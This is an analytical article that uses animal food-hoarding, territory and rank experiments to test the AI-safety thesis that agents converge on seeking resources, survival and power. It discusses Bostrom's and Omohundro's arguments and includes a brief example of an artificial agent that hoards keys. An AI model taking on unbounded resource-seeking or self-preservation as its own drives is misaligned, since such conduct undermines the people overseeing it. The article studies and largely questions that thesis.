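# Do animals seek resources beyond their needs? Hoarding, territory and dominance as evidence about instrumental convergence

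## What would count as convergent resource-seeking in an animal?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with widely different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources, survival and power. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the thesis to think about artificial intelligence, mostly machines that did not yet exist.

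Jays and squirrels store food, songbirds and reef fish defend territories, and monkeys compete for rank. Stored energy, space and rank are general-purpose resources because each serves many different ends. If agents in general tend to accumulate such resources, animals should too. But animals are an awkward test, because the agents in the original argument have one objective each, whereas an animal has hunger, thirst, fear, sexual motivation and so on, with no single objective above them. *The Selfish Machine* also recounts a dispute among researchers over whether evolved creatures are a fair comparison for AI at all. To judge whether animal behaviour counts for or against the thesis, we first need to know what the thesis predicts and what an observer would need to see.

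### The thesis and its parts

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including a drive to acquire resources. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so it develops subgoals of getting both. Nothing in the goal of winning at chess counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. The argument also applies to other goals, because space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). A robot with the goal of proving theorems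 would therefore seek much the same things.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the instrumental convergence thesis in the form that later writers often start from. Bostrom argues that some instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes acquiring resources, self-preservation, protecting one's present goals, better cognition and better technology. Even an agent with a modest goal may keep seeking resources. Bostrom imagines one that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still use extra resources to keep checking that it really has. As long as checking doesn't require giving up something it values more, it has no reason to stop.

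Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower can sometimes resist. He observes that we would not normally say people have a drive to file tax returns, although filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal in modern societies. Researchers who study animals use the word in the psychological sense he wanted to avoid, to mean a motivational state, such as hunger or fear, that makes an animal pursue one kind of outcome.

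In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three of the claims that go by the name of instrumental convergence. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help an agent reach its final goal, for many goals and in many situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that these agents would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

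Bostrom's formulation moves from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit in a single sentence, but Thorstad thinks this step is harder than it looks because agents have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people find the idea of ruling the world unappealing, whatever their chances of success. He concludes that the leading informal arguments do not establish the catastrophic claim, and neither do the mathematical power-seeking theorems he examined in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024).

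Animal behaviour bears mainly on Goal Pursuit. Goal Realization concerns what would help an agent, and ecologists can sometimes confirm it for a given species and resource, but the dispute is not about that. General-purpose resources are plainly useful to many animals, so we can observe whether they pursue them, and how hard. Animals offer no direct evidence on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because they are in no position to disempower people, but they bear on it indirectly. If animals regularly stop acquiring resources because they have enough, then the step from "agents pursue resources" to "agents pursue resources without limit" needs an extra argument. Their behaviour would not show this if they stopped only because they could not get more.

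### What an animal is after

Natural selection favours fitness, an organism's expected genetic contribution to later generations, but fitness is not what the animal wants. Selection in past environments built mechanisms that served fitness there, and the living animal runs those mechanisms in whatever surroundings it meets. Such an animal is usually called an "adaptation-executer", as opposed to a "fitness-maximizer". Treating food, space and rank as instrumental to a final goal of leaving as many descendants as possible would make the test far too easy, because every useful acquisition would confirm the thesis. It would also rest on what *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) calls a "seductive error". Evolution is a feedback process that looks a little like goal-seeking, and some psychological mechanisms really do seek goals, so people mistake the "goal" of evolution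 for the goal of the organism.

Biologists distinguish the proximate explanation of a behaviour, which is the mechanism in the animal, from the ultimate explanation, which is why selection favoured it. In *Cause and Effect in Biology*, the zoologist Mayr (1961) asked why the warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire started south on the night of 25 August. The ultimate explanation is that warblers eat insects and would starve if they stayed for the winter, so selection favoured ancestors that left. A proximate explanation would include factors such as the shortening days and their effect on the bird's hormones. Neither requires the bird to know anything about winter. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* interprets Mayr as holding that the warbler need not have any goal, let alone the goal of reproducing.

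The word "ultimate" confuses people, and *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) reports that Mayr himself later recommended "evolutionary" instead. The paper also describes how the ethologist Niko Tinbergen subdivided the scheme. Proximate explanation covers a trait's mechanism and how it develops in the individual, while evolutionary explanation covers the trait's history and the advantage it gave. Learning is therefore part of the proximate explanation. An animal that has learned to like something has acquired a new mechanism, and selection accounts only for its capacity to learn.

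The two levels can differ widely when surroundings change. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from early childhood, and later showed no sexual interest in one another. Tooby and Cosmides explain this by a mechanism against incest that treats long companionship in early childhood as a sign of kinship. That sign was reliable among human ancestors, but in the kibbutzim it was wrong and led the mechanism to steer people away from suitable partners. Appetite works the same way. As *Adaptation executors*, a page on the forum LessWrong, points out, people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not start to crave lettuce.

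If an animal has final goals, they are in its bundle of drives, so evidence for Goal Pursuit has to come from what those drives make it do. This evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from arbitrary machines would be, because natural selection shaped the drives of all animals. When a jay and a squirrel both hoard, the likeness may reflect selection for fitness in both lineages rather than any tendency of different goals to converge on the same means. Selection does seem to have favoured stores, space and rank in lineages with very different ways of life, as one would expect if such things are useful for nearly everything, but this supports Goal Realization more than Goal Pursuit.

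### Two routes to the same behaviour

An animal may seek a general-purpose resource because it represents some future end and sees that the resource would serve that end. Alternatively, selection or learning may have made the resource attractive in itself, so that the animal pursues it with no further end in view. Both processes can lead to the same hoarding, but only the first involves instrumental reasoning.

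Bostrom draws a similar contrast about survival. Humans often seem to place some final value on staying alive. An artificial agent might place none on it and still protect itself, because it can do more for its goals if it continues to exist. Both would avoid danger, so an observer could not tell the two motives apart from that behavior alone.

Learning can quickly turn a means into an end. Thorstad describes an artificial agent that developed a goal of collecting keys while learning to open chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

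In that case, an agent that reasons about means loses interest in keys when there is nothing left to open, while an agent that simply likes keys does not. Bostrom argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise its instrumental reasons, so if animals acquire resources by reasoning, the more intelligent ones should do it more consistently and in more kinds of situation. A built-in attraction need not depend on intelligence, so it could be as strong in an ant as in an ape.

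If an animal stores food that it never touches, the unused food is evidence that the animal wasn't reasoning about means, even though such hoarding looks like a perfect example of convergent resource-seeking. An animal that was reasoning about means would probably have stopped earlier, unless it was insuring itself against a bad winter.

Selection might produce animals that behave as if they reasoned. Omohundro argues that competition pushes species in that direction, because rivals exploit irrational behaviour and selection then tends to remove it. But he adds that evolution can act only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. So an evolved animal may act like a sensible planner in the conditions its ancestors met, but do badly outside them.

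### Having enough and running out of reach

An animal may stop acquiring a resource because its motive is bounded and it no longer wants more, or because its capability is bounded and getting more is impossible or takes too much effort or risk, even though it still wants more. These cases can look the same to an observer. Suppose two people each leave a restaurant after one plate of pasta, one because he is full and the other because he has run out of money. An observer could tell them apart by offering each a free second plate, which only the second person would want.

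Much of what biologists see of wild animals they see from across the street. Four questions help to get closer.

1. Does acquisition exceed use? Surplus is what an animal acquires beyond what it will use, and the figure means little without a stated period. A store that looks absurd in October may be gone by March. One that would last through two average winters may be barely enough for the worst winter in ten. An observer therefore needs to know how much the animal actually used, and how much its needs vary from year to year.

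2. Does acquisition stop when the animal has met its needs? Satiation is the weakening of a drive once the animal has obtained enough of its object. An experimenter can supply the resource freely and watch whether the animal slackens. If it carries on regardless, present need is not what keeps it going. If it stops, satiation is one explanation, but a full burrow is another.

3. Does acquisition fall when costs rise? The costs may be effort, time, injury or exposure to predators. A fall means that the resource competes with other things in the control of the animal's behaviour. It does not mean that the animal has had enough, because even an insatiable agent would ease off. Bostrom allows as much: agents without a cheap way of acquiring resources may often find that more of them are not worth the investment. If acquisition did not fall at all, that would be the more surprising result, and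 would suggest a drive out of step with its surroundings.

4. Does acquisition resume when a constraint disappears? This is the free second plate. An experimenter removes a rival, brings the food closer or makes an area safe. If the animal then takes more, capability was the limit. If nothing changes, a bounded motive is the better reading, provided that the animal has had time to notice and that no other constraint has taken over.

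Removing constraints matters most for the original argument, because Bostrom relies so heavily on resources becoming easier to obtain. He notes that people usually seek far more than their basic needs require, and that much of this accumulation has social motives such as status and mates. But he argues that an agent without social rivals would not necessarily settle for a modest amount, because mature technology would make further resources so easy to obtain that even a marginal benefit would justify collecting them. In effect, he expects agents to stop when acquiring more is too difficult and to resume when it becomes easier. Thorstad's remark that most people would decline to rule the world, even as a gift, points the other way, at least for humans.

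When an agent has several drives, its behavior is harder to classify than the restaurant example suggests. In the bank example, Thorstad has a use for the money, but getting it would mean giving up too much else that he values. By the definitions above, this is a bounded capability, even though he would like more money. A hungry mouse that stays in its burrow while an owl is nearby is in the same position. It still wants to eat, but its fear outweighs its hunger until the owl leaves, and then it comes out to feed.

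## How does a bundle of drives decide how much to acquire?

The hungry mouse that stays in its burrow while an owl is nearby cannot feed and hide at the same time. In 1975 the biologists McFarland and Sibly started from this limitation in an influential paper on animal decisions. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* states their premise more simply, that animals cannot do more than one thing at a time. An animal gathering food gives up time it could spend finding mates or staying safe, and that loss is an opportunity cost of the food. So how much an animal collects depends on its other drives as well as its hunger.

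### One body, several motives

McFarland and Sibly, among others, have argued that because all drives have to act through the same muscles, something in the animal probably compares them on one scale, called a common currency. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, points out that the phrase covers two claims. A common currency may be a pattern that an observer finds in an animal's choices, as when a biologist scores every behaviour by its contribution to fitness, or it may be something inside the animal that produces the choices.

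Some evidence suggests that animals compare different rewards on a single internal scale. Spurrett describes experiments by Shizgal and Conover in which rats chose between pleasant tastes and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats valued a combination of the two at roughly the sum of its parts, which is hard to explain unless the brain measures both on one scale. But other animals do without such a scale. The giant sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* eats almost any animal matter it runs into, including other slugs' eggs. A hormone released during laying keeps it from eating its own eggs by inhibiting the movement of its mouth.

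*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* lists further alternatives, such as fixed rules, habits, and rankings that record which option is better but not by how much. The hormone switches off the slug's feeding however good the meal is, whereas an animal with a currency can give up a little food for a lot of safety. Such an animal should stop collecting when the next mouthful is worth less to it than the next best use of its time. It may still want the mouthful, so stopping would be a case of bounded capability.

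### Reward as a return to balance

Reinforcement learning is a theory of how agents learn from rewards, but it doesn't specify what makes something rewarding for an animal. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed that an outcome is rewarding if it brings the body closer to its set points, meaning the ideal levels of glucose, water, temperature and so on. They begin with the total distance from all the set points:

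$$D(H_t) = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left| h_i^* - h_{i,t} \right|^{n} \right)^{1/m}$$

Here N is the number of variables the body regulates, h_{i,t} is the level of variable i at time t, and h_i^* is its set point. H_t stands for the whole list of levels at time t. The constants n and m determine how heavily large deviations count and how deviations combine. If both equal 2, D is the ordinary straight-line distance. Keramati and Gutkin call D the "drive", although it merges hunger, thirst and the rest into one number. An outcome K_t, which is a list of changes to the variables, then brings a reward equal to the fall in D:

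$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of food and 3 units short of water, and n and m are both 2. Its distance from balance is 5. Eating 4 units of food reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. Without the thirst, the same meal would have brought a reward of 4, so thirst makes food less rewarding. Eating 8 units would overshoot the set point by 4 and leave the distance at 5, for a reward of 0.

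Keramati and Gutkin prefer n larger than m, and both above 1, because rewards then also shrink as the animal fills up, which models satiation. With n = 4 and m = 2, an animal that lacks four units of food and nothing else gets a reward of 7 from the first unit and 1 from the last.

They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward minimises its deviations from the set points over time, if it gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Without this discounting, it would lose nothing by becoming dangerously cold if it warmed up again later. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) suggest thinking of animals as foraging for ways to control their internal state rather than for rewards, a view on which an animal can be a maximiser and still stop eating.

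The formula may give the animal a single objective, minimising D, if the brain really computes D and the formula isn't just a summary of the animal's choices. But each variable keeps its own set point. Extra food does not make up for missing water, and once the food deficit is gone, D gives no reason to eat more. Even very palatable food need not remove the limit. Keramati and Gutkin model such food by adding a bonus that does not depend on need, and their simulated animal still settles at a level above its set point.

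Surplus and deficit are less symmetrical in real bodies than in the formula. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) observes that a sated agent would not drive itself back to the threshold of hunger, and offers a version in which only deficits count. A surplus then brings neither reward nor punishment, so only the effort of getting more would discourage the animal. Schneider, Benton and colleagues (2017), in *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*, question whether food intake and body weight have set points. They argue that the body must keep the supply of fuel to its cells steady, and that intake and weight have to vary to make that possible. An energy deficit reliably makes animals eat more, but a surplus less reliably makes them eat less, and the resulting fat is useful in a famine.

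Hoarded food is even harder to fit into the formula, because a seed in a burrow has no effect on the animal's blood. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water they could drink, but not for water delivered by tube straight to the stomach. Yet water by either route counted towards the total at which they stopped. So the signal that makes an animal seek something can differ from the signal that makes it stop, and hoarded food never reaches the stomach to produce a stop signal there. If hoarders stop, something else must stop them, such as the sight of the pile or a lack of room.

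Learning can at least explain why an animal acts before it feels a deficit. In another experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, experimenters gave animals a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. The model reproduces this because a small deviation now can prevent a larger one later. By the same logic, an animal could learn to collect food ahead of a shortage if it had lived through enough of them.

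### Hamsters choosing between food and a mate

Wild Syrian hamsters leave their burrows for only about 90 minutes a day, around dawn and dusk, so a female that spends time with a male has less time to gather food. Schneider's laboratory recreated this choice with a T-shaped set of tunnels. The female's home cage was at the foot of the T, with food at the end of one arm and a sexually experienced male at the end of the other.

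In one experiment, some females could eat as much as they liked, while others received 75% of their usual intake for 4, 8 or 12 days. Two more groups received the reduced ration for 12 days, then unlimited food for 4 or 8 days. An observer scored each female's behaviour every five seconds for 15 minutes, and after 90 minutes the experimenters weighed the food she had eaten and hoarded.

After 8 and 12 days of food restriction, females hoarded significantly more, left fewer of the scent marks that solicit males, and spent less of their time with the male, according to *Food Restriction-Induced Changes in Gonadotropin-Inhibiting Hormone Cells*. Hoarding gradually declined when unlimited food returned. But the restricted females did not eat significantly more during the test, and their copulatory behaviour did not change. They adopted lordosis, the motionless, arched posture that lets a male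 mount, as often and for as long as fully fed females did.

Hungry females did not always favor food over mating. Klingerman, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2010), in *Energetic challenges unmask the role of ovarian hormones*, tested females on each day of the four-day reproductive cycle after eight days at 75% rations. They hoarded little on the night of ovulation and strongly preferred the male. Benton, Russo and colleagues (2018), in *Food restriction-induced changes in motivation differ with stages of the estrous cycle*, point out that fully fed females prefer males on all four days. When food is plentiful, there is little conflict between feeding and mating for hormones to resolve. Hormones also affect the choice between food and mating in female rats. In *Ovarian Hormones Mediate Changes in Adaptive Choice and Motivation in Female Rats*, females worked harder for a food pellet than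 for a mate until hormone treatment made their effort for each about equal.

Cold affected the hamsters much as short rations did. Females kept at 5 °C with unlimited food hoarded a lot and showed little sexual motivation on three of the four days, so their need for energy mattered rather than a lack of food. Females with running wheels also lost interest in males on those three days, but they ate more and hoarded little. Schneider and colleagues had not expected this, and it suggests that eating and hoarding are not simply driven by the same hunger.

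Animals respond to internal signals that usually track their needs, so their priorities can shift even when they lack nothing. When experimenters infused a brain peptide called RFRP-3 into fully fed hamsters, the females spent less time with males and hoarded more, though not as much as underfed ones. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* reports that activating hunger-related neurons in well-fed male mice similarly turned them away from other mice and towards food.

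These experiments fit Keramati and Gutkin's formula only in part, because it describes what the hamsters sought better than what they found rewarding. The formula predicts that hunger should make other outcomes less rewarding, and underfed hamsters did seek males less. But *Food restriction dissociates sexual motivation, sexual performance, and the rewarding consequences* (Klingerman, Patel and colleagues, 2011) found that underfed females came to prefer a place associated with mating just as fully fed females did. Copulation therefore seems to have stayed rewarding, at least under mild food restriction and as far as a place preference can measure it.

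The hamsters hoarded more when they needed more energy and less when food returned, as we would expect from a bounded motive. But a 90-minute test can't show whether there is a limit to how large a hoard they would build.

### How much food is enough for winter?

Suppose that winter lasts between 100 and 200 days, with all lengths equally likely, and an animal has to fill its store beforehand. A day's food is worth 1 if the animal needs it and 0 if it doesn't. Storing it subtracts 0.1 from that value in either case. Another day's food is worth storing as long as the chance of needing it is above 0.1. The chance that winter outlasts a store of S days is (200 − S)/100, which falls to 0.1 when S is 190.

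So the best store covers 190 days, although the average winter lasts only 150. Food remains in nine springs out of ten, and the average surplus is about 40 days' worth. The animal wants 190 days' food and no more, though someone who dug up its burrow every spring might see the leftovers and conclude that it can never have enough. It doesn't need to do the calculation, since selection could have given it a drive that stops at about the right point.

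The answer depends on the assumptions, and some matter much more than others.

If the cost of storage falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best store grows from 190 days' food to 199. If storage is free, it grows to 200 and stops there, because no winter lasts 201 days. Removing the cost entirely therefore adds only ten days' food, although Bostrom expected agents to keep collecting when the cost of resources becomes very low. Raising the value of a needed meal has the same effect as cutting the cost, since the best store depends only on the ratio between them.

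**Needs with no upper limit.** Suppose that winter still lasts at least 100 days and 150 on average, but has no maximum length. After day 100, the chance that it is still going on shrinks by about 2% each day. The best store is then 215 days' food at a cost of 0.1 and 330 at a cost of 0.01, and every further tenfold cut in cost adds another 115 days. There is still a best store at any given cost, but it grows without limit as the cost approaches zero.

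The limit disappears if leftovers are useful enough. Suppose each day's food left over in spring is worth 0.2, however much is left, because a mother can turn it into milk. Each day's food is then worth at least twice what the animal gives up to store it, whatever the winter is like. The animal should keep storing until the burrow is full or it has to give up more to store each day's food.

**Several drives can draw on one store.** Suppose instead that the food also has to feed the young in spring, which takes between 0 and 100 days' food, again with all amounts equally likely. Any food left after that is worthless. If each drive filled its own store, the animal would collect 190 days' food for winter and 90 for the young, or 280 in all. A shared store needs only about 255, because a long winter and a litter that needs a lot of food rarely come together. If they always did, sharing would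 save nothing. Sharing also cuts the average surplus from 81 days' food to 57. A resource that serves more ends is worth collecting in larger amounts, as the instrumental convergence thesis would suggest, but the total is still limited if each need is.

### When enough depends on rivals

A squirrel needs enough acorns to last the winter, however many its neighbor has stored. But when animals compete for relative position, the amount each needs depends on how much the other has. Suppose two animals compete for a position worth 10, which goes to whichever has more of some resource, and acquiring each unit of that resource lowers an animal's net gain by 0.1. If one has 30 units, the other needs 31, and then the first needs 32, so no fixed amount is enough. If both double their holdings, neither is better placed than before.

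The contest has a limit, because acquiring more than 100 units takes more than the position is worth. But this limit depends on how much each unit takes to acquire. If that amount falls to 0.01, the limit rises from 100 units to 1,000, whereas the same reduction added only nine days' food to the store for a winter of at most 200 days. Competition for relative position can therefore produce very large holdings even if neither animal has any use for the resource itself.

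A resource such as a territory can both feed its owner and keep rivals away from mates, so its size alone doesn't show which purpose matters more. Changing what the rivals have is more informative. An animal competing for position should acquire more when its rivals gain and less when they disappear. An animal storing against need should respond little to its rivals' stores, unless the rivals steal from it or eat food it would have collected. This complicates the test of removing a rival to see whether an animal takes more, because an animal that takes less may still want to be ahead but have no rivals left to compete with.

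If animals store food against future need, they should hoard more after deprivation, a prediction researchers have tested in rats and Siberian hamsters. They should also store more where winters vary more, even if the average winter is no longer. Removing food from a full store should restart hoarding, and adding food to a half-empty one should end it sooner. If an animal keeps hoarding at the same rate beside a pile it could never finish, with no rival and no other use for the food, the most likely explanation is a drive that doesn't respond to how much is already stored.

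## Do animals that store food stop when they have enough?

A laboratory rat that has lost weight will carry food home and pile it up. The physiologist Cabanac and colleagues used this habit to find out when rats stop hoarding. In *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight and cost*, rats foraged for two hours a day in a zigzag alley chilled to −15 °C, with a large supply of food 1, 4 or 16 metres from a warm shelter. The experimenters gradually lowered the rats' weight by leaving longer gaps between sessions, then let them regain it. In each session they weighed the food the rats ate and the food they took back to the shelter.

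The rats ate the same amount however thin they were and however far away the food was. But the mass they hoarded rose in a straight line as their weight fell:

$$H = a + bW$$

Here H is the mass of food hoarded, W is body weight, and b is negative. The line reaches zero at a weight of −a/b, which we can call W*. If k stands for −b, a rat below that weight hoards

$$H = k\,(W^* - W)$$

Moving the food farther away reduced k but did not change W*. For illustration, suppose k is 2 when the food is near and 0.5 when it is far. A rat 50 grams below W* would hoard 100 grams of near food or 25 grams of far food, but a rat at W* would hoard nothing at either distance.

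The rats seem to have stopped because they lost the motive to hoard, not because fetching food took too much effort. If effort had stopped them, they should have kept hoarding at higher weights when the food was only a metre away, but the threshold didn't move. The threshold is only the point where a fitted line crosses zero, so a rat slightly above it may still carry off an occasional pellet.

Cabanac and Gosselin (1996), in *Ponderostat*, asked whether hoarding depends on body fat in particular. They tested three rats every other day at various weights, then anaesthetised them and estimated their fat from their bodies' electrical conductivity. The fatter a rat was, the less it hoarded. Fat could be the signal, but the experiment can't show that it is, because fat and weight presumably changed together in these three animals.

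Body fat could therefore act as a delayed stop signal for hoarding. A thin rat collects food, eats it over the following days, gets fatter and loses interest in collecting. Because this rule doesn't depend on the size of the pile, a thin rat that already has more food than it could ever eat should keep adding to the pile until it has regained its weight.

Siberian hamsters also respond to hunger by hoarding. Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider (2013), in *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior*, report that a period without food makes them hoard much more but barely changes how much they eat. Ghrelin, a hormone that rises during food deprivation, strongly stimulates their hoarding.

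Animals may hoard even when they are well fed. Brandt's voles, which live in the grasslands of Mongolia and northern China, store food for the winter. In *Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2011) gave each of 20 males a home cage connected by a tube to a second cage containing food. Over four weeks with plenty to eat, 14 of the voles hoarded food. The experimenters dropped the other six, which hoarded little or nothing, and then deprived seven of the 14 of food for 48 hours. When food returned, the deprived voles hoarded 140% more than the fed ones in the first two hours but ate no more.

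The seven fed voles kept hoarding at about the same rate from session to session, although they had never gone short of food. So deprivation increases hoarding from a baseline that is above zero in some voles and close to zero in others on the same diet. A fed vole might be preparing for winter. To find out whether it would ever have enough, we would need to watch it for months, as biologists have done with wild squirrels.

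### Larders in the Yukon

Red squirrels in the southwest Yukon live mainly on white spruce seeds. Each squirrel defends a territory around a midden, a heap of old cone scales where it stores fresh cones in autumn. According to *A future food boom rescues the negative effects of early-life adversity*, the trees produce an enormous crop every three to seven years and few or no cones in between. A good harvest may therefore have to last several winters.

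In *Sex-specific effects of capital resources on reproductive timing and success*, Haines, Delaney and colleagues (2022) estimated larder size 517 times in the autumns of 2007 to 2013. The average was 13,894 cones (19,733 for males and 9,281 for females), and the largest estimate was 146,048. The team counted the cones in small squares and scaled up to the area of the midden, so the most extreme figures are rough.

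Whether these larders are too large depends on how much a squirrel needs, and estimates disagree. The University of Guelph's *In the Squirrel World, Prime Real Estate is Determined By Previous Owner* (2019) equates 1,300 cones with 17 days of survival, or about 76 cones a day. At that rate, the average larder lasts six months, but winter food is short for about eight. The largest would last more than five years, longer than most of these squirrels live. But the ecologist LaMontagne estimated in 2007 that a squirrel needs at least 7,200 cones to survive the winter and breed in spring. By that estimate, the average larder holds nearly twice the minimum. Squirrels also eat stored mushrooms and spruce buds, which may explain part of the difference.

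A statistical model based on 34 squirrels in the winter of 2008–09 estimated the risk of death at about 8% for a squirrel with an average hoard, roughly 7,800 cones that year, and 100% for one with no hoard. Even so, four of the eleven squirrels that died had more than 10,000 cones. LaMontagne, Williams and colleagues (2013), in *Linking intraspecific variation in territory size, cone supply, and survival*, studied four years of poor cone crops and found that hoard size predicted winter survival better than territory size did. The number of cones growing on a territory did not predict survival.

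Many squirrels die with food still stored. Northern Woodlands' *Seed Money* reports that they typically leave large quantities uneaten, and whichever squirrel takes over the territory gets the cones. One larder stayed in use for 31 years under 13 owners. According to the University of Guelph, a squirrel that takes over from a male starts with about 1,300 more cones than one that takes over from a female, and produces 50% more pups over its lifetime. The squirrels did not get their territories at random, so the extra cones may not explain the whole difference in pups. Still, food that the dead owner didn't need can be very useful to a young squirrel with no store of its own.

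A squirrel's surplus food can benefit later occupants of its territory, but this is mostly a side effect. Boutin et al. (2000) considered the idea that animals hold extra resources to pass on to their offspring, and squirrel mothers do sometimes give up territories to their young. But *Indirect effects on fitness between individuals that have never met* reports that the squirrels that inherit a hoard are almost always unrelated to the previous owner. Selection would not favour spending all autumn storing food for unrelated young.

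### What squirrels do when the larder is already full

If squirrels store cones only until they reach a target, those that still have plenty of old cones in August should harvest fewer new ones. Biologists in the Yukon tested this with 12 years of caching records. They could tell old cones, which are brown, from new ones, which are green and purple. Squirrels with more old cones also harvested more new ones.

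That correlation could arise even if leftovers made squirrels gather slightly less, because a vigorous animal on a good territory might have both a large store left over and a large new harvest. The biologists therefore also used a feeding experiment to change how much food squirrels had left. Researchers in the Yukon feeding programme hung buckets of peanut butter over middens during the winter. Each bucket held a kilogram, enough to cover a squirrel's basal metabolism (the energy its body uses at rest) for about 70 days.

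The fed squirrels had more old cones left after the winter, presumably because they had eaten peanut butter instead. Their larger stores were again associated with larger new harvests in the autumn. If leftovers reduced the drive to store, these squirrels should have gathered fewer new cones.

In a third test, the biologists changed the larders during the harvest, adding cones to 12 and removing them from another 12. The squirrels that lost cones did not work harder to replace them. Both groups became less active and spent more time in their nests, so adding cones did not produce a distinctive slowdown. With 12 squirrels in each group, the test could have missed a modest response, and the disturbance may have kept the animals in their nests. But if squirrels store towards a target, removing food should restart hoarding and adding food should end it sooner, and both of these predictions failed.

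*Variation in resource acquisition in a food-caching mammal* (2023), a doctoral thesis on squirrels in the same region, also found that caching varied with the amount of food already stored. Caching was not associated with body fat or body mass, so unlike the rats, these squirrels don't seem to store less as they get fatter.

One comparison suggests that squirrels may store less when they have enough food. In the autumn of 2008, when the trees bore only about two cones each, the ecologists Donald and Boutin compared a site where squirrels received peanut butter with one where they did not. Squirrels at the fed site had stored an average of 659 new cones, against 4,271 at the other. Satiation could explain part of this difference, but the fed site also had more than twice as many squirrels per hectare competing for the crop. Crowding alone would not explain a sixfold difference if the trees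 at both sites were equally productive. The comparison covers only two sites in a single year, so the 12-year records deserve more weight.

The squirrels may already store as many cones as they can. They have only a few weeks to harvest between late August, when the cones ripen, and the time the cones open and shed their seeds. Harvesting is also exhausting, with energy use reaching about four times the basal rate. If the squirrels are already at their limit, they can't collect more to make up for a loss, and this would be a case of bounded capability. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the squirrels that became less active after losing cones, unless the disturbance caused the drop in activity.

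A simple rule of storing cones while they are available would fit most of these results. The season ends the harvest every September, so there may have been little selection for a mechanism that ends it sooner. A squirrel following this rule would stop each year without any sense of having enough.

### Why store more than a winter's food?

Clark's nutcracker, a bird of the crow family in western North America, also appears to store far more than it needs. Vander Wall and Balda estimated in 1977 that each bird in an Arizona flock buried 22,000 to 33,000 pinyon pine seeds in one autumn, containing roughly two to three times the energy it would need for the winter. Nutcrackers also feed stored seeds to their young and lose some to rodents, so the true surplus is smaller than it appears.

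#### Theft

An animal that expects to lose some of its food should store a limited amount extra. In the winter-store calculation, the best store rises from 190 days' food to about 252 if thieves take 26% of whatever the animal stores, and by less than a day if they take 0.3%.

Both rates come from studies of red squirrels. Gerhardt estimated the higher one in Vermont. Donald and Boutin found the lower one in the Yukon by hiding coloured pins in 9,900 cones and searching the middens for them with metal detectors the following spring. Only seven of the 51 squirrels that survived the winter had stolen any cones. Yukon squirrels will steal from an unguarded midden, though. When the experimenters removed 44 owners for up to two hours, intruders arrived in 31 cases and usually took food. An owner on its midden keeps out nearly all intruders, so theft can explain very little of the surplus in Yukon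 larders.

Theft may matter more where squirrels are crowded. In *Evolutionary lability of food caching behaviour in mammals*, Mahoney and Pasch found that a related red squirrel in Arizona stored more of its food in larders when population density was higher, but climate made no such difference. In the University of Arizona's *Squirreling it away*, Pasch suggests that squirrels that see or hear others hurry to collect cones before their neighbours take them, and may also be making up for thefts. Competition for the same cones could produce larger stores even without theft.

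Scatter-hoarders, which hide food in many small caches instead of one larder, usually can't guard it. In experiments with artificial caches, thieves have taken between 2% and 30% of the food per day. Even at 2% a day, less than 5% of a store would remain after 150 days. If storing a day's food takes effort worth a tenth of that food, the animal would get back less than it put in, and a bigger hoard couldn't make up the loss. Real losses may be lower. *Are High Pilferage Rates Influenced by Experimental Design?* describes an earlier experiment on willow tits in which thieves took more of the caches close to a bird feeder, but this pattern disappeared when the feeder was absent.

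High rates of theft raise the question of why animals store food at all. Andersson and Krebs (1978) argued that for storing to persist, the animal that stores an item must be more likely than any other to recover it. Suppose ten birds share a wood, and each is equally likely to find any buried seed. A bird that buries nothing gets the same share as the rest without doing the work, so it does better than they do. The bird that buries a seed therefore needs an advantage in recovering it, such as remembering where it is, that is large enough to outweigh the work of storing it.

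Vander Wall and Jenkins (2003) added that animals with overlapping ranges steal from one another. A chipmunk that loses half its seeds may recover much of the loss by taking its neighbours' seeds, which explains how storers can tolerate heavy theft. But a chipmunk that steals without storing could still do well unless storers keep some advantage in recovering their own food. An observer could easily overestimate the surplus, because other storers eat much of the food that one animal leaves uneaten.

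#### Rot and forgotten caches

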